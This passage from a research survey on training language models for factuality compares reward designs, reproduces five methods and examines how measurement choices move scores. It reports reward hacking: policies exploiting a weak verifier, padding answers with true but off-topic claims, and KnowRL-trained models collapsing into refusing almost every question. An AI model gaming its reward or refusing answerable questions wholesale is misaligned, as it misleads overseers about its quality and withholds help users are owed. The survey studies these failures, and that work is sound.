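If the rest of the answer is certain to be correct, the policy should add the statement only if it is more than 93% likely to be true. If the rest has a 10% chance of being fully supported, the threshold falls to 56%. Replacing $G$ with the share of supported sentences would avoid this, because each further error would still lower the reward.

### Why Binary RAR kept its correct claims

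Binary RAR also uses an all-or-nothing reward, but it removed hardly any correct claims from biographies. Much of the difference probably comes from how accurate the answers were before training, since about 70% of the claims in those biographies were false.

Before training, Qwen3-4B was already fairly accurate on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a document. Its answers averaged 9.5 factual sentences, and 44% of the answers were fully supported, which implies that about nine in ten sentences were supported if errors are independent. Training that rewarded only support cut the average to 4.6 sentences, so it must have removed roughly half the supported sentences, and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43. On LongFact, where only 17% of answers were fully supported before training, the same training removed about three sentences per answer without reducing coverage.

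The KL penalty is another likely reason. Chen, Asai and colleagues needed a strong enough penalty to keep answers informative. Wang and colleagues list no KL penalty in their training settings, and they used a learning rate three times as high. Binary RAR's early-stopping rule would also have rejected a model whose creative-writing score had halved.

The starting model can be only part of the explanation, because both groups trained Qwen3-4B. Binary RAR barely changed Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests (12.6 before and 12.5 after). Wang and colleagues took their creative-writing prompts from the same benchmark. The model does matter, though, since DeepSeek lost coverage on all four factual tests and Qwen on only two.

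The prompts and the rule for judging responses also differed. Half of Wang and colleagues' prompts came with a document. For those prompts, a response lost the reward if it contained even one sentence the document did not support, whereas Binary RAR penalized only contradictions.

Finally, a stable claim count does not guarantee stable coverage. A biography could drop the main reason a person is famous and add the name of their school without changing the count. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their result shows that the policy maintained the amount of correct information, but not whether it kept the most important information.

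### When a rubric rewards too much

Rewarding coverage alone can also make answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in rubrics for medical and scientific questions rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

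They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics and had three frontier models compare its medical answers with those of the untrained model. When given the rubric, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

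These results came from a run with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the policy also learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The share of newly credited points that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the verifier had credited an answer that gave only one part of a two-part point, or that mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim.

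Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a measure of precision that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, their method gives each rubric point one unit of credit and divides it among the sentences that address the point. Three sentences that repeat one fact get a third each, and a sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. If $P$ is the share of sentences that pass both tests and $C$ is the weighted share of rubric points covered, the reward is

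$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $C$, which stays low if either score is low. An answer with $P=0.9$ and $C=0.1$ scores 0.18, while a simple average would give it 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the answers.

| Reward | Coverage | Correct and necessary sentences | Average length | Win rate against untrained model |
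|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| General preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision ($\beta=1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The combined reward kept most of the gain in coverage without the extra length. The general preference reward won almost as many comparisons but led to lower coverage, even though its judge was told to consider the rubric. Averaging precision and coverage instead of using their harmonic mean reduced coverage to 26.2%, because the policy could offset omissions with higher precision. The added rewards that Wang and colleagues tested also let a policy offset omissions this way.

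The precision score counts false and unnecessary sentences together, so its rise from 46.6% to 53.2% is not a measure of factuality. A language model also judged correctness without checking claims against retrieved evidence.

### Rewarding facts the model can recall

A checklist written by stronger models may include facts that the model being trained never learned, and rewarding it for covering them could encourage it to make up claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF) avoids this by building each checklist from the model's own answers. Before training, the model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks every claim against Wikipedia. The checklist keeps the important supported claims, about 11 per question for Qwen2.5-14B.

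If an answer states $a$ of these facts correctly, contradicts $b$ and omits $m$, its recall reward is $a/(a+b+m)$ and its precision reward is $a/(a+b)$. An answer that states six facts correctly, contradicts two and omits two gets a recall reward of 0.6 and a precision reward of 0.75. A third reward, for claims outside the checklist, is the average score from a truthfulness model that learned from verified claims in the sampled answers, so training needs no searches. The main version gives this third reward a weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

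The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B trained with different parts of the reward. LongWiki tests long answers on Wikipedia topics, and its recall figures are recall at 32.

| Reward | Biographies: precision | LongWiki: recall | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
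| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made LongWiki answers far more precise but cut their recall nearly in half. Adding the checklist restored the recall and kept about 40% of the gain in precision. These runs had no KL penalty, so a reward for content can preserve detail without one. The win rates are high partly because the model before this training had no instruction tuning and relied on ten examples in its prompt.

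In another comparison, which started from a fine-tuned 14B model, a simpler reward based on FActScore and the number of claims came close to KLCF. Its F1@64 was 0.685 on LongFact, compared with 0.692 for KLCF, and 0.247 on FACTORY, compared with 0.242. But F1@64 counts any supported claim, so it does not measure the main advantage a checklist should have. On LongFact, GPT-4.1 preferred KLCF's answers to the fine-tuned model's in 79.3% of comparisons, and preferred the simpler reward's answers to the fine-tuned model's in 70.3%.

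KLCF's checklist is also limited to facts the model states in its eight attempts. If an important fact never appears in them, the policy is not penalized for omitting it.

### Adding a bonus for completeness

Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaFu*, use a coarser check. Their system answers questions about a person's past activity on Tencent's advertising and recommendation platform, working from a compressed record. A judge with access to the original text rates each answer as complete, partial or missing, and looks for four kinds of error. The reward is

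$$r=b(\text{completeness})-0.45\,e_{\text{fabrication}}-0.24\,e_{\text{date}}-0.24\,e_{\text{logic}}-0.07\,e_{\text{missed}},$$

where $b$ is the completeness bonus and each $e$ is 1 if the answer contains that error. A missed detection means saying that the record contains nothing relevant when it does.

On 1,000 test questions, training reduced the share of answers with fabrications from 33.5% to 4.5% and raised the share of fully correct answers from 56% to 90%. The share of complete answers rose by half a percentage point, to 91.5%. Human raters checked a subset and found almost the same changes.

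Missed detections rose by 1.5 points, as expected from the reward weights. The penalty for a fabrication is more than six times the penalty for a missed detection. Ignoring the completeness bonus, if the policy is unsure whether a relevant entry exists, naming one raises the expected reward only if it is more than 87% likely to be right.

Hui and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, so the experiment does not establish that the bonus kept the answers complete. The judge also rated completeness only for the parts of a request that the answer addressed, so it could miss a part that the answer skipped entirely. Because the system has a record to consult, the result concerns faithfulness to that record. A model answering from memory may have no correct fact to replace an invented one.

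## Testing whether the trained model is more factual

Most published gains in factuality are reported by the researchers who designed the method, and they often score the trained model with the same verifier that supplied its rewards. A more demanding test has seven parts, each of which checks for a different way the score could rise without the model becoming more factual.

| Part of the test | Failure it reveals |
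|---|---|
| Train every method from one starting model, and test that model too | The gain came from a better starting model |
| Use a verifier and a judge that played no part in training | The policy learned to exploit one verifier's mistakes |
| Count only claims that are both supported and relevant | The policy pads its answers with true statements about something else |
| Report the number of supported claims | Precision rose because the policy says less |
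| Report the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and not attempted, with accuracy on the attempted ones | Errors fell through blanket refusal, or correct answers rose through guessing |
| Test mathematics, programming and general requests | Training damaged other abilities |
| Have people check a sample of claims without seeing the automatic verdicts | The verifier's errors look like the model's |

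A judge's general preference can't replace the verifier. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without reasoning training. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68.0% of the time, even though QwQ's average precision was 38.3% and Qwen's was 51.4%.

### Rebuilding five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, the graded reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO), and FAITH. FAITH samples several answers to each question and estimates from their agreement whether the model knows the answer. It writes the estimate into the prompt, trains the policy with PPO on rewards that depend on the estimate, and then corrects the answers using retrieved documents.

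The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setup. None of the five reproduced in full.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100, in points | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
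| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| | Precision on Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH, without the correction stage | Average change in precision, in points | +1.2 | +0.3 |

When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME, both FLAME and standard training had higher FActScores than published, but FLAME's advantage shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The lower win rate is harder to interpret. Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for the original reward models, which were never released, and for the original GPT-4 judge, which is no longer available. They could not tell how much of the drop the substitutes caused.

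FactAlign gave the clearest positive result. On 190 prompts, its released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2) than Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model it started from. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, so the gain did not come from longer answers or from saying less. Retraining Gemma 2B with the same method made it worse. That run left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed in, and their own model trained without it also failed to improve. The gain therefore seems to depend on the data mixture as well as the sentence-level loss.

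FAITH's estimates were informative, since the model answered questions that the estimator classified as known more than twice as accurately as the others. But the trained policy almost never abstained, even though the estimator classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

### Refusal collapse in KnowRL

KnowRL's reward favors refusing unless an answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, so a small model facing hard questions should learn to refuse nearly all of them. This happened in four of five training runs. The table gives the share of questions refused at three stages of training. The released code uses a learning rate ten times the one in the paper.

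| Training run | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage first, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No supervised stage, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| The same, with a bug in the factuality reward fixed | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No supervised stage, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Supervised stage first, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

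The bug left out the tag that opens the model's reasoning, which cut the number of facts the reward could check from 11.8 to 5.3 per response. Fixing it did not prevent the collapse. Amatya and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing supervised stage and the high learning rate.

Those settings determine how quickly the policy collapses, but the incentive to collapse comes from the reward. The stable run ended with an average reward of about −0.64. Each refusal earns 1 point, so a policy that refused every question would average at least 0, even if it lost a point for bad formatting each time. The policy in the stable run still answered some questions because training had not yet reached the higher-scoring behavior of refusing them all.

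The released KnowRL model moved much further in that direction. Its published accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions nearly tripled, but its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Out of 500 questions, the starting model attempted 449 and got 9 right, while the trained model attempted 35 and got 2 right. If the starting model had kept a random 35 of its attempts, it would have had at least two correct answers about 15% of the time. The higher accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned which questions to refuse.

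### Five methods from one starting model

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all five methods and tested the resulting models the same way. GPT-4o graded their answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: abstained | SimpleQA: accuracy on attempted | TruthfulQA: correct | TruthfulQA: abstained | TruthfulQA: accuracy on attempted |
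|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 41.6% | 10.8% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 42.4% | 10.8% | 47.5% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 11.1% | 48.9% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 12.4% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 23.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

No method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model on either test. FactGRPO had the most correct answers on SimpleQA and the highest combined score, which the study defined as the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. Its share of correct answers was less than 2 percentage points above the untrained model's, but its share of wrong answers was 53.4%, compared with 15.4%. If the score had been the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, FactGRPO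 would have scored −48 and the untrained model −12.

On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25. Both losses were already present after the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning, so the rewards did not cause them. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning turned 38 wrong answers into correct ones and 42 correct answers into wrong ones. If reinforcement learning had no effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three quarters of the time.

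The researchers scored each long answer twice with VeriScore, the second time crediting only supported claims that were relevant to the request. The table covers 490 biographies and 248 fact-seeking requests from Alpaca-Fact. F1@K uses only relevant claims, with K set at 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact.

| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: relevant precision | Biographies: F1@K | Alpaca-Fact: precision | Alpaca-Fact: relevant precision | Alpaca-Fact: F1@K |
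|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 | 61.8% | 49.1% | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 | 62.1% | 50.0% | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 | 59.8% | 48.4% | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 | 58.2% | 47.1% | 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 | 62.4% | 47.1% | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 | 10.1% | 9.7% | 1.2 |

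Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One was FAITH's relevant precision on biographies, which is an artifact of very short answers. FAITH's supervised stage, which uses short reference answers as targets, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1@K on biographies, which was not significant with K set to 23 instead of 20.

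Online training did no better than offline training. In each method, the final stage changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points compared with the supervised stage alone, and none of these changes was significant.

### Rewarding true statements about the wrong subject

Some replies in the reproduction drifted off topic, much as the Leon Wildes reply drifted into immigration law. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a FactGRPO model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer received 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward. An answer about "Shaolin (humorist)" described the Shaolin Temple and received 0.84, and one about Rangi Te Kanawa switched to the singer Kiri Te Kanawa and received 0.67.

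These examples come from a first run in which Amatya and colleagues accidentally omitted the relevance term. They repeated the training with the term, and the results hardly changed. The term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, and the judge awarded it in about a third of cases, so it contributed only 0.03 to the average reward. Answers with more true but irrelevant claims still tended to receive higher rewards.

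Such claims therefore raise the reward, but it is less clear that training taught the policy to make them. At least one appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which is at the low end of the range for the models that wrote full answers. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered biography precision by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had the larger drop, 15 points compared with 13.

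The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusting for length where needed. FLAME's reward was higher for the untrained model's answers than for FLAME's own, and KnowRL's reward was nearly the same for KnowRL's answers as for the untrained model's. The researchers conclude that the rewards favor length, format or brevity over factuality. Another explanation is that training raised the rewards too little. FactGRPO's average reward rose by only 0.014 during its first run, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence of what a policy would do if it learned to earn that reward consistently.

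### How far the measurement moves the score

Several choices about measurement changed the scores more than training did.

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the same answers or the same model |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results | Precision falls by about 20 points |
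| Raise K from 5 to 29 in F1@K | The untrained model's biography score falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
| Grade TruthfulQA with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of the grades change |
| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Use a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 | F1@100 shifts by about 19 points |

The relevance and Wikipedia figures exclude FAITH, whose answers were too short to be comparable.

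Whether a method appears to improve factuality can also depend on the evidence used to check its claims. Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search results supported. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly lower than the untrained model's with web evidence, but significantly higher with Wikipedia.

Repeating the same measurement can give different results. Two runs of the claim extractor on the same answer produced identical lists in fewer than half of cases. In a separate check on 64 prompts, scoring one model twice gave F1@100 scores 1.5 points apart. Comparing models on the same prompts in the same session removes some of this noise, but not the randomness in claim extraction.

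Two of the paper's authors checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. When the two agreed on a claim, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but on only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims had support in the evidence that the two authors saw.

If these rates applied to all the untrained model's biographies, the measured precision of 35.1% would correspond to a true figure of roughly

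$$0.351\times0.97+0.649\times0.35\approx0.57.$$

This is only a rough estimate, because the sample was deliberately balanced between accepted and rejected claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones, and it leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed. But it suggests that absolute precision scores can be far too low. If the same verdicts were used as rewards in training, about a third of the penalties would fall on supported claims.

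The relevance labels had a similar bias. The annotators confirmed 99% of the claims that the filter kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true drop in precision from filtering is probably smaller than the measured one. They agreed with each other only 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim, which limits how accurate any automatic verifier can appear.

### What the small training budget leaves open

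In the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues tested these methods at a smaller scale than the original papers did. They used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, and trained each method only once. They ran FactGRPO for 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number. The original run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues updated all the model's weights and used 40 H100 processors for training and sampling, plus 32 more to run the verifier. The reproduction does not refute the original method at full scale, and Amatya and colleagues describe their FactGRPO run as a test with a tenth of the budget.

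But the shorter reinforcement learning stage cannot explain the whole gap. In the original study, supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca-Fact. In the reproduction, supervised fine-tuning on the same released data changed precision by only 0.2 points on each set. The cause could be the fine-tuning method, the prompts or how the models generated answers. The untrained model's biography precision also differed by about 9 points between the two studies, so part of the gap may come from differences in the tests.

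The reproduction of FLAME did not improve Llama 3.1 8B on the common benchmark, but this is weak evidence against the method as published. FLAME fine-tunes a model on its own answers to fact-seeking prompts, whereas the reproduction used answers that Llama-2 70B had written.

The benchmark also has no mathematics or programming questions, and VeriScore isn't independent of FactGRPO, which uses a version of it as a reward. That overlap should have helped FactGRPO, so the absence of a clear gain is more informative. The tests could still miss small improvements. FactAlign answered about 16 more TruthfulQA questions correctly than the untrained model, too few to distinguish from chance. Its released model had shown a real gain on a different task.

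### What laboratories report

AI labs test much stronger models but usually publish less about how the tests work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test using ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings that allow little reasoning.

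The first measure is coarse, because a response with one wrong date counts the same as one full of made-up claims. The second is narrower, but a model can improve on it by leaving out the disputed statement, whether or not it knows the right answer. Neither measure distinguishes a model that corrects an error from one that avoids making the claim. The choice of conversations may also favor the newer model, because they contain mistakes its predecessors made. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use.

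The same card reports medical scores adjusted for length, because longer answers can satisfy more points on a rubric. On HealthBench, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. It reversed the ranking of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-5.5's answers were about 550 characters longer. GPT-5.5 fell from 58.4 to 56.5, while Sol rose from 55.6 to 57.0. HealthBench measures the overall quality of medical answers, so these scores are not factuality rates.

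Anthropic reports abstention more directly in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. When answering factual questions from memory, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. If that score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, the additional answers were right about half the time or slightly less. A reader who saw only the number of correct answers would not know that wrong answers had also increased.

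The strongest models answer far more factual questions correctly on public benchmarks than the models in the reproduction. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4% on the original SimpleQA, from which Google derived the newer test. A model that can answer more questions correctly could lose more correct answers by abstaining, so results from small models may not carry over to stronger ones.

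Published scores can also depend on how much computing effort a model used. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's highest score at any effort setting for each evaluation. Choosing the highest score makes random variation look like improvement. If five settings had the same true accuracy and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.2 points on average. The best scores on two tests may also come from different settings, so a user might not get both at once.
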